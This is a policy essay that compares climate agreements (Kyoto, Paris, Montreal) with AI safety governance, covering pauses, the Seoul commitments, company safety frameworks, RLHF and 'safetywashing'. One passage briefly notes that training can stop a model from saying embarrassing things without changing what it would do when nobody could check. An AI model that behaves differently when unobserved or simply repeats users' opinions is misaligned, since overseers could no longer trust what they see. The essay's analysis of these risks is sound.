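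Amodei's plan has some elements of a club. He wants democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports for restraining China: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Such controls can reduce leakage by slowing China down, but they give it no reason to join the club, because they don't offer Chinese developers more chips in return for becoming safer.

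Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that, at the highest capability levels, developers should be able to protect their models against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. Under this standard, members of the regime would not have to treat each other as threats, so each new member could also make security easier for the rest.

Restricting market access works best against companies that need customers. A large economy could ban the sale of AI systems, domestic or foreign, that had not passed its safety tests, and careless foreign developers would then gain nothing there from lower standards. But a developer that gives its models away has no sales to lose, and one that uses a dangerous system only internally may never submit it for testing. Limits on chips affect both kinds of developer, because they apply before training.

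Iverson's two tiers would be harder to apply to AI. A country that charges half the carbon price can make a useful contribution, but a developer that applies only half of a safety standard may still be able to cause the whole catastrophe.

### How to measure the rate

The hardest part is finding out what rivals would have done without the pause. Evaluators working inside several companies could record each company's planned training dates, chip orders and hiring before a rival announced a pause, then check whether those plans changed. If Anthropic paused and its rivals kept to their plans, there was almost no leakage through their development. If they brought training forward or bought chips that Anthropic had given up, the change would give an estimate of m. Sales data could show how many customers switched.

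One pause would not be enough evidence, because companies change their plans for many reasons. Researchers would need to study several pauses of different lengths, preferably ones that rivals had not expected. Longer pauses matter most, because moving investment takes time.

Estimating k is harder because nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly. Evaluators could run the same tests on each developer's models and compare how easily people can misuse them, how often they deceive their users and how quickly the company notices. These tests would give only a rough ratio, but that might be enough. If no more than a fifth of the work moved, rivals would have to be more than five times as dangerous for a pause to do harm through replacement alone. The companies would also have to report how much safety research they gained or lost during the pause, and whether their rivals used it.

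## Does caution pay for itself?

Caution can benefit whoever practices it, although the arguments about free-riding and leakage both rest on the assumption that it is a burden. A country that closes coal plants gets a slightly cooler planet and also cleaner air, mostly within its own borders. Economists call the cleaner air a co-benefit, meaning a gain, beyond the reduction in risk, that goes to whoever takes the measure. If co-benefits are large, countries will cut emissions without a treaty, and AI developers may make their systems safer because customers prefer safer systems.

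### Adding a private gain to the model

Suppose that in the ten-country model each unit of cuts also brings a private gain of a to the country that makes it. The country's payoff becomes

a·q + b·Q − c·q²/2.

A country acting alone now cuts (a + b)/c instead of b/c, while a planner would ask it to cut (a + n·b)/c. With b = c = 1, the cuts per country are as follows.

| Private gain per unit | Acting alone | Joint optimum | Share achieved alone |
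|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| 5 | 6 | 15 | 40% |
| 10 | 11 | 20 | 55% |

The share rises, but each country still falls 9 units short in every row. The private gain doesn't help a treaty grow either. It raises the cuts of members and outsiders equally, so it doesn't affect a country's choice between staying and leaving, and the limit is still three members. With a private gain of 5, a treaty of three raises total cuts from 60 to 66, the same 6-unit increase as with no private gain.

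Co-benefits eliminate free-riding completely only if they are large enough that each country would cut all its emissions out of self-interest. If each country emitted just 6 units, a country with a private gain of 5 would cut all 6 on its own.

### Carbon prices in a country's own interest

Parry, Veung and Heine (2014), in *How Much Carbon Pricing is in Countries' Own Interests?*, estimated the carbon price that a government should charge even if it cares nothing about the climate. They studied the 20 largest emitters, which produced 80% of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide in 2010. They added up the local harm from burning coal, gas, gasoline and diesel: deaths from air pollution and, for motor fuels, congestion, accidents and road damage. They then subtracted existing fuel taxes and weighted each fuel by its share of the emission cuts that a carbon price would cause.

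The average price for the 20 countries was $57.50 per tonne, more than the US government's estimate at the time of $35 per tonne for climate damage worldwide. China's price was $63, nearly all of it from burning less coal, and the American price was $36. Saudi Arabia's was $291, largely because it subsidized fuel. Brazil's was −$23, because its fuel taxes already exceeded the local harm. If all 20 countries had charged these prices, their emissions would have been 13.5% lower.

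Other studies of health gains give similar figures. Parry and colleagues cite a review that found averages of $44 per tonne in developed countries and $81 in developing ones, and a 2013 study by West and colleagues that put the global average in 2030 between $50 and $380. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers value a risk to life and how deadly they think pollution is. In the IMF study, lowering or raising the value of all local harm by half moves the average price to $29 or $86.

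The study leaves out leakage and the losses of countries that export fuel. The gains it estimates depend on how governments use the revenue. Using it to cut income taxes roughly doubles the benefits, but if governments waste it, the costs exceed the co-benefits.

A more basic difficulty is that a government can clean the air without cutting carbon by fitting filters to its coal plants. The main estimates assume that coal plants already have pollution controls. When Parry and colleagues instead used the average for all existing plants, China's price rose from $63 to $122. A government that installs filters first therefore loses much of its private reason to burn less coal.

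By these figures, governments had a selfish reason to charge substantial carbon prices in 2010, yet most did not. Free-riding can't explain why a country would pass up its own gain, but resistance from coal companies and motorists can.

### Can a large economy gain by decarbonizing alone?

A country also keeps part of the climate benefit of its own cuts. This part is b in the model, which is distinct from a co-benefit but has the same effect if it is large enough. In *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) argue that b for the United States and the European Union is about ten times as large as economists had thought.

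Most earlier studies compared a country's output in its hotter and cooler years. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) instead used natural swings in global temperature, from causes such as El Niño and volcanic eruptions. They found that these swings predict droughts, storms and extreme heat much better than local temperature does. They estimate that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world output by more than 20%, compared with 1% to 3% in earlier work.

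For the United States and the EU, they traced how such swings affected output over the following ten years and converted the effect into the domestic damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The damage came to $226 for the United States and $216 for the EU, against $22 and $28 when they used local temperature. They then compared the damage, adjusted for cuts spread out to 2050, with an American estimate of the cost of each further cut. The share of its economy that each would find worth decarbonizing if it acted alone was as follows:

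| Climate damage counted | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 23% |
| Estimated from local temperature | 30% | 32% |
| Estimated from global temperature | 86% | 84% |

Free-riding remains a problem under these figures. The same method puts worldwide damage at $1,367 per tonne, so five sixths of the benefit of an American cut goes abroad. The United States would still make most of the cuts alone, because the remaining sixth covers the cost of all but the most expensive ones. A country with an economy a tenth the size and similar vulnerability would gain only about $23 per tonne, and would have as much reason to free-ride as before.

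The result depends on a damage estimate that other economists dispute. Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argue that nobody can reliably estimate climate damage from historical data, because the relationship between climate and the economy varies too much between places and over time. Curtin adds that Bilal and Känzig's method treats a tenth of a degree of warming from El Niño as equivalent to a tenth from climate change, and that results from their main dataset are sensitive to El Niño. Bilal and Känzig report similar estimates when they exclude El Niño. Astier et al. (2026) object that such methods rely on assumptions about how weather in one country affects others that are unlikely to hold if countries trade.

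Conventional estimates are fragile too. When Curtin and Burgess removed 6 of the more than 6,000 observations from one well-known study based on local temperature, the estimated effect shrank by about a quarter.

Bilal and Känzig's 2026 revision puts worldwide damage at $1,207 per tonne, with a 95% confidence interval from $399 to $2,015. At the bottom of that range, an American share of one sixth would be worth about $66 per tonne, less than the $80 they give as the average cost of decarbonization measures. The case for acting alone is therefore plausible for the largest economies but far from certain.

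### Cheaper solar panels and batteries

According to the first row of the table, which depends on none of this, 23% of the American economy could decarbonize at no net cost even if warming did no harm. Solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper since 2010, the year the IMF study covers, and the cheapest cuts are now in electricity and transport. Governments once had to value clean air or a stable climate to justify those cuts, but they can now make some of them to save money.

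This helps most with the early emissions cuts. The costs of later cuts rise steeply, to more than $240 per tonne for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and free-riding becomes a problem again.

### Which safety work sells?

AI developers also earn a private return on some kinds of safety work. In the earlier example of four developers, extra sales worth 3 would be enough to make one of them pay for the whole safety technique. The table sorts the main kinds of safety work by what they are likely to earn.

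| Safety work | What the developer gains | Where the gain stops |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, following instructions | A more useful product | Failures too rare for customers to notice |
| Resistance to misuse | Fewer scandals and lawsuits | Refusals that annoy honest customers |
| Security of model weights | Rivals can't steal the product | Defenses against foreign governments |
| Research on rare, severe failures | Little before a failure happens | Almost at once |
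| Delay | Time to fix faults | Customers leave for a rival |

Catastrophic risk lies mostly in the table's right-hand column and last two rows. Anthropic's policy fits this pattern, since the company promises to try to match rivals' cheap safeguards but only recommends security against foreign governments.

### How training on human feedback became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method to become a commercial one. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 as a first step in alignment. He expected it to fail eventually, because people can't always judge whether an AI system's actions are good. But most researchers thought that training on expensive human judgments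 was impractical, so few were interested in its deeper problems. He wanted to show that it worked so that they would start on those problems.

Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people's judgments from the start instead of simulated ones. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished a first project with language models in 2019. A follow-up project made the method ready for use in products, and other colleagues added it to products. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained this way, in late 2022.

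People disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka credited RLHF with most of that success and guessed that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of investment into AI. Christiano answered that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good the underlying models already were. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic chatbot, which he considered commercially unviable and which seemed to have been trained without RLHF. This is some evidence for his view, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about Sydney's training.

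Either way, RLHF spread without a treaty or a law. Developers adopted it because it made their products better, as the co-benefit argument predicts.

### How much "safety" is just capability?

If safety sells because it makes a system more useful, some of what developers call safety may just be capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on that test.

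| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore improve many of its safety scores just by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

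The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may differ for today's models. It also did not measure costs or sales. Resistance to misuse did not improve with capability, but a company might still pay for it to avoid a scandal.

### When the co-benefit adds to the danger

A safety measure that makes AI more useful also brings in money and customers, which can speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Suppose a measure lowers the risk from a given level of AI development by a share s, while the extra development it causes raises the risk by a share g. Total risk goes up if

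(1 − s)(1 + g) > 1, or g > s/(1 − s).

A safety measure that cuts risk by 20% still increases risk overall if it speeds up development enough to raise the remaining risk by more than 25%. The developer may adopt it anyway, because it gains sales from the measure and bears only part of the risk.

Clean air has only a weak counterpart to this. Some air pollution cools the planet, so removing it allows a little more warming, but closing a coal plant also prevents carbon dioxide emissions every year afterward.

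Christiano gave three replies to this objection. First, safety researchers are a small part of the field, so they add little to its speed. Second, keeping AI less useful to delay it is like keeping taxes painful so that voters will oppose them. Third, such a delay may only lead to faster progress later, when people discover what the systems can do. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated ChatGPT's effect at 8 to 16 weeks, and worried more that it had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race. If Christiano's figures are about right, even a modest gain in safety was worth the acceleration, but a race would do much more harm, which is harder to measure in weeks.

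Some safety work may also make money without reducing the risk at all, like a filter on a coal plant that cleans the air but doesn't cut carbon emissions. Training can stop a model from saying embarrassing things without changing what it would do when nobody could check. Critics of RLHF made this complaint, and Christiano replied that developers would find other quick fixes without it. He agreed that work on RLHF is not automatically work on safety, and he wanted more research on failures that are very rare but very harmful, and on cases where people can't judge a model's answers.

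### What spending and prices could show

Developers could settle much of this by recording the staff time and computing power each safety measure takes, and the sales it wins and loses. Measures that bring in more than they cost don't need an agreement or a subsidy. If monitoring a model for misuse costs $30 million a year and wins $20 million in contracts, only the net cost of $10 million needs one.

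The effect of caution on sales is the hardest part to estimate, because a safer model usually differs from its rivals in other ways. A company could give an extra safeguard to randomly chosen customers and compare how many renew and what they will pay. Such a trial would work for safeguards that affect reliability or refusals, which customers notice, but not for those that protect against a catastrophe none of them has seen.

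Tracking developers' safety spending over time would help to separate free-riding from co-benefits. A developer that cuts its research on rare failures after a rival publishes its own is probably free-riding, while one that spends more may be competing for customers or staff who care about safety. To test the objection about speed, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a safety technique and one without, and compare their capability as well as their safety. They would also need sales figures, because a technique that adds nothing to a model's capability can still speed up the field by bringing in money.

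## From Kyoto's targets to Paris's pledges

When caution isn't in a country's own interest, governments need an agreement, and they have tried two designs for climate. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for rich countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets every country choose its own target.

### Kyoto's penalty and the countries that avoided it

Kyoto required industrialized countries to bring their emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5% below the 1990 level on average. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. Each rich country received a fixed number of emission permits for the five years and could buy more from other countries or earn them by paying for cuts in poorer ones.

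A country that emitted more than its permits allowed had to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30%, so a country that was 100 million tonnes over had to cut an extra 130 million tonnes. It also lost the right to sell permits. But governments still had to negotiate the next period's targets, so a country facing the penalty could hold out for a target loose enough to absorb it. It could also avoid the penalty by leaving the treaty with a year's notice.

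Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6% below 1990 levels, but they had risen well above that target. In December 2011 its government announced that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol, saying that buying enough permits would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The United States never joined the protocol. Months before the Kyoto talks ended, its Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones.

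Japan, Russia and New Zealand then took on no targets for the second period, 2013–2020. The countries with targets produced roughly 15% of global emissions. The amendment containing those targets took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

Because Kyoto's penalty applied only to members, a harsher one would have given Canada more reason to leave and done nothing to bring in the United States.

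### Did Kyoto cut emissions?

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that all 36 participating countries met their targets, and only nine needed permits or credits from abroad. Together the 36 countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. But most of that surplus had little to do with climate policy. Heavy industry in Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries collapsed after 1990, the base year for the targets, leaving those countries with about 2.2 billion tonnes of spare permits a year.

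A better test compares countries that took on targets with similar countries that did not. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) did this with data up to 2007 and estimated that Kyoto targets reduced emissions inside a country by about 7%. But the country's carbon footprint, which also counts the emissions from making its imports, did not fall. Imported emissions had grown relative to domestic ones.

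Taken literally, this means that nearly all of the cut leaked abroad, far more than models of climate policy usually predict. One reason for doubt is that China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before most countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports soared. The comparison with countries outside Kyoto removes part of that effect, but only if Chinese goods displaced production in both groups to the same extent. The data also end before the target period began. Kyoto probably caused some cuts at home, and its effect on global emissions was small.

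### How the Paris cycle works

Paris replaced negotiated targets with a cycle:

1. Every five years, each country submits a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate target that it sets for itself.
2. Every two years, it reports its emissions and its progress, and outside experts review the report.
3. Every five years, governments assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake". The first ended in 2023 and the next is due in 2028.
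4. Each country then submits a new NDC, which is supposed to go further than its last one.

Countries have a legal duty to submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC) but not to achieve it, and the committee that oversees compliance can't punish anyone. Under this kind of system, called pledge-and-review, the only sanction is public comparison.

Many developing countries split their NDC into an unconditional part and a part that depends on outside help, usually money or technology. The conditional part is more a request for payment than an offer to match other countries' cuts, so it does little about the fear of acting alone. The conditional parts are also fairly small, totalling about 3 billion tonnes a year by 2030, or 5% of today's emissions, according to Carbon Brief's article on the UN Environment Programme's 2022 assessment.

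The rule that each NDC should exceed the last compares a pledge with the previous pledge, not with what would happen anyway. Suppose a country emits 100 units and its existing policies will bring it down to 80 by 2035. If it previously pledged to cut emissions to 95 by then and now pledges 90, it has followed the rule and will easily meet its target, but the new pledge won't reduce its emissions any further.

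Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, writes that countries on track to meet their NDCs have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would deliver. China has pledged to cut emissions by 7% to 10% from their peak by 2035, and it has a habit of setting modest targets, according to Dawn's *World will overshoot 1.5°C climate goal, UN says* (2025). A high rate of met pledges is therefore poor evidence that pledging works.

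### The results in 2026

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares pledges with the Paris temperature goals. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the executive summary of the October 2026 edition, which covers new NDCs from about two thirds of all countries. The table shows how much these NDCs would cut global emissions from the 2025 level and how large a cut the temperature goals require.

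| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New NDCs, fully carried out | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest possible overshoot | 18% | 45% |

UNEP no longer considers it possible to keep warming to 1.5°C throughout the century. Even its best remaining scenario has warming peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C, and then relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

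Global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion. Growth has slowed from 1.7% a year before Paris to 0.8% since. If emissions had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would now be about 5 billion tonnes higher.

The Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, makes its own projections. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November, finds that progress has stalled for five years. The table compares recent estimates of warming by 2100. The figures for UNEP's 2024 and 2025 editions come from UN News (2025), and those for 2026 from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

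| | If countries keep their NDCs | On current policies |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |

If every government kept its NDC, warming would be only 0.1°C or 0.2°C lower than under current policies, so broken promises are the smaller part of the problem. The larger part is the gap between the NDCs and the goal of staying well below 2°C. Including countries' long-term targets, such as net zero emissions by 2050, lowers the Climate Action Tracker's estimate to 2.1°C, but most of those targets are due long after today's governments will have left office.

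Small year-to-year changes in projected warming mean little. The Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies runs from 2.2°C to 3.4°C. UNEP announced a 0.3°C improvement in 2025, but 0.1°C of that came from a change of method, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C.

### The American withdrawal and the failed pact

In January 2026, the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time and faced no penalty. The Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06°C to 0.07°C to projected warming by 2100. That figure excludes any warming caused by other countries weakening their own plans in response, which could be larger. The Tracker says that Canada and New Zealand are also rolling back climate policy, although both are still members.

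Leaving did not end scrutiny of the United States. According to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, the US government asked UNEP to remove American data from its 2025 report, and UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, refused. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions without its cooperation, so public comparison is harder to escape than a fine under Kyoto.

In November 2026, governments met in Antalya, Turkey, for COP31, the annual UN climate conference. Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, proposed an "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours because it contained no clear language on curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The conference still adopted many decisions, most of them limited or procedural.

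The countries that blocked the pact wanted more action. UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so reluctant governments can keep strong language out of a text, and ambitious ones can then reject what is left. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries agreed to a target of getting 35% of the energy they consume from electricity by 2035. Such coalitions can act without the most reluctant countries, but those countries remain free to do nothing.

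### Did the pledges work, or did solar panels get cheap?

UNEP estimates that the world was heading for 3°C to 3.5°C of warming when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and is heading for 2.8°C now. Dawn puts the 2015 figure at around 4°C. Projected warming has therefore fallen by between 0.2°C and 1.2°C, and people disagree about the cause of the drop as well as its size.

UNEP credits Paris with a key role in lowering the projections and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). On this reading, the pledges gave ministries a deadline and showed investors where policy was heading. In October 2025 the UN used countries' plans to forecast a fall in global emissions for the first time, Insurance Journal's *UN Sees World's Emissions Falling 10% by 2035* (2025) reported.

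The other reading is that technology deserves the credit. Solar and wind power have grown faster, and fossil fuels more slowly, than even the most optimistic forecasts made around the time of Paris. Governments that build solar farms to save money would do so without a treaty. This reading also explains why so many countries do better than their own targets.

The readings overlap, since subsidies helped make solar panels cheap. But Germany began its large solar subsidies in 2000, and Chinese factories were already producing on a huge scale before 2015. National policy deserves much of the credit for cheap panels, and Paris could have contributed only to what came later. Nearly every country joined, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the agreement.

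Technology seems to explain most of the improvement better than the pledges do. If pledges were the main cause, projections should fall noticeably when governments submit new NDCs, but UNEP said the 2025 round had "barely moved the needle". The effect of pledges should also be easier to isolate where the source of emissions has no cheap, popular substitute. More than 100 countries promised in 2021 to help cut global methane emissions by 30% by 2030, yet the Climate Action Tracker finds that these emissions rose by 3.5% between 2020 and 2023. This evidence isn't conclusive, because China, India and Russia did not join the pledge.

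### Why the Montreal Protocol did better

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, dealt mainly with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. It first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. Members soon tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996. Every country has now joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls.

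The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would have lost most of its suppliers and export markets for them. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund that pays their added costs. Members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, whereas decisions at UN climate conferences require consensus.

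These rules addressed an easier problem than Kyoto's did. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could profit from selling the substitutes. DuPont, the largest, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) compares the two treaties' expected effects on the United States, in billions of dollars.

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
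|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same CFC cuts by the US alone | 1,363 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 |

Even if it phased out CFCs on its own, the United States stood to gain 65 times its costs, mainly through fewer deaths from skin cancer, so it had no reason to free-ride. The estimate of Kyoto's benefit is old, but even with Bilal and Känzig's tenfold higher figure for climate damage, the benefit would be about $120 billion, still well below the cost.

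Cheap substitutes can explain why the United States led the negotiations, but they explain less well why poorer countries with less skin cancer joined. For those countries, the trade ban and the fund probably mattered more. A similar ban would be much harder to use for climate, because making almost any product emits carbon. Border charges and climate clubs attempt a milder version of such a ban.

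### What could carry over to other risks

Kyoto's problem with penalties applies to any treaty that countries can quit. Unless a treaty also penalizes outsiders, the countries most likely to be penalized will leave. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban did penalize outsiders, and it worked partly because members made nearly all of the product that outsiders needed.

Voluntary pledges are good at getting countries to join a treaty but much less good at changing what they do. A treaty that relies on pledges needs an independent forecast of what each member would have done anyway. The Climate Action Tracker makes such forecasts and ignores any target that is weaker than the country's current policies. Reviewers can do this for emissions because all countries measure them in tonnes, but when a risk has no common unit, members can describe almost anything as progress.

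Spending money to make the safer option cheaper may achieve more than spending it on negotiations. It also makes later negotiations easier, because members have less to lose by agreeing. The Montreal Protocol's members at first asked for only half of the eventual cut, then tightened the rules once substitutes were available. This approach suits any problem where nobody yet knows how much the remedy will cost.

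The five-year cycle carries over less well to AI. A weak round of climate pledges does limited and fairly predictable damage before the next one, but after a sudden AI catastrophe there may be no next round. Some AI risks also change too quickly for a five-year schedule. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double almost 17 times between one stocktake and the next.

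## The Seoul AI commitments compared with Paris pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges by AI companies to write and publish their own rules for dangerous AI models. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. As with NDCs, each company chooses its own target, and the commitments contain no penalty for missing it.

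### What the companies promised

The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI later joined, bringing the total to 20. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the last additions to 7 February 2025.

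The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had until the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a safety framework for severe risks. In it, the company has to:

- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds;
- say what it will do if a model reaches one;
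- explain what part governments and other outsiders play in checking all this.

Each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't get the model's risks below its thresholds. The UK government stressed in its press release that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted this too.

Each company sets its own thresholds and could set them so high that it would never have to stop. Under the commitments, it should take advice from its home government "as appropriate", and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company can change its approach as the science develops, provided it publishes its reasons.

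### Seoul and Paris side by side

| | NDCs under the Paris Agreement | Frameworks under the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who pledges | Nearly every country | 20 companies |
| Common goal | Keep warming well below 2°C | Keep severe risks below thresholds that each company sets |
| Unit of account | Tonnes of greenhouse gases | None |
| Deadline | A new NDC every five years | One framework by February 2025 |
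| Rule for later pledges | Each should go further than the last | Changes allowed, with published reasons |
| Collective review | A global stocktake every five years | None |
| Cost of leaving | No penalty | No penalty |

The most important difference is that safety frameworks have no common unit, so nobody can add them up as UNEP adds up NDCs. For example, Amazon sets "critical capability thresholds" for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while Microsoft sorts models into levels from low to critical and requires further review for the top two, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even if every company stated its limit as a probability, the limits would not cap the total risk. If 12 companies each accepted an independent 1% risk of catastrophe a year, the combined risk would be about 11% a year.

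The Seoul commitments also have no equivalent of the Paris rule against submitting a weaker NDC than before. A company can loosen its framework and still comply with the Seoul text as long as it explains why. Governments did not set up a stocktake at the Paris AI summit or at the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026. Independent groups have taken on that job, much as the Climate Action Tracker does for NDCs.

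The Seoul commitments go further than Paris pledges in one respect. A country that misses its NDC doesn't have to do anything, whereas the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold. The climate equivalent would be a country promising to close its power stations once it had used up its carbon budget.

### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit. By March 2025, the month after the deadline, METR (2025) counted 12 frameworks, including a draft from xAI. Nine of the 17 companies that started without a framework had therefore produced one.

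Progress then stopped, and at the end of 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed 12 frameworks. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, which puts compliance at 60%. The rate for new NDCs is similar, at about two thirds of countries.

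In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework. Mistral responded, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalizes open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. That response addresses who should apply the safeguards, but doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised.

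### What the frameworks are worth

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

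The table sets their scores beside the grades that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave for safety frameworks.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No framework | D− |
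| Alibaba | No | No framework | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No framework | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework | F |

The two assessments agree on the leaders, but they aren't independent. Stelling and colleagues work mainly at SaferAI, a research organization whose indicators and evidence the institute also used. SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Several of the institute's seven reviewers share its concerns.

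The most damaging result is that every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders could verify. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to tell when a model has crossed a risk threshold, but most companies use words like "severe" without defining them. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6%.

These scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI had promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them.

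### Promises that got weaker

xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final framework without them. The final version also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. Where the draft committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately, the company now says only that it "may" do so.

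Google DeepMind loosened its framework in 2025 as well. One threshold had covered AI that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 pace. The new version refers only to a substantial acceleration. Google DeepMind can also now justify releasing a model by arguing that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. If they are right, both companies arguably broke the Seoul rule on publishing reasons. Anthropic followed that rule when it dropped its implied pledge to pause, but its new policy makes exceptions for dangerous rivals that were not in the Seoul promise. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause.

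Standards that depend on competitors can weaken without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose two companies each allow their next model to be 0.2 percentage points riskier than the other's latest. If the first model carries a 1% risk and they take turns releasing models, the eleventh can carry 3%. Climate pledges don't weaken this way, because one country's weak NDC doesn't change what another country has promised.

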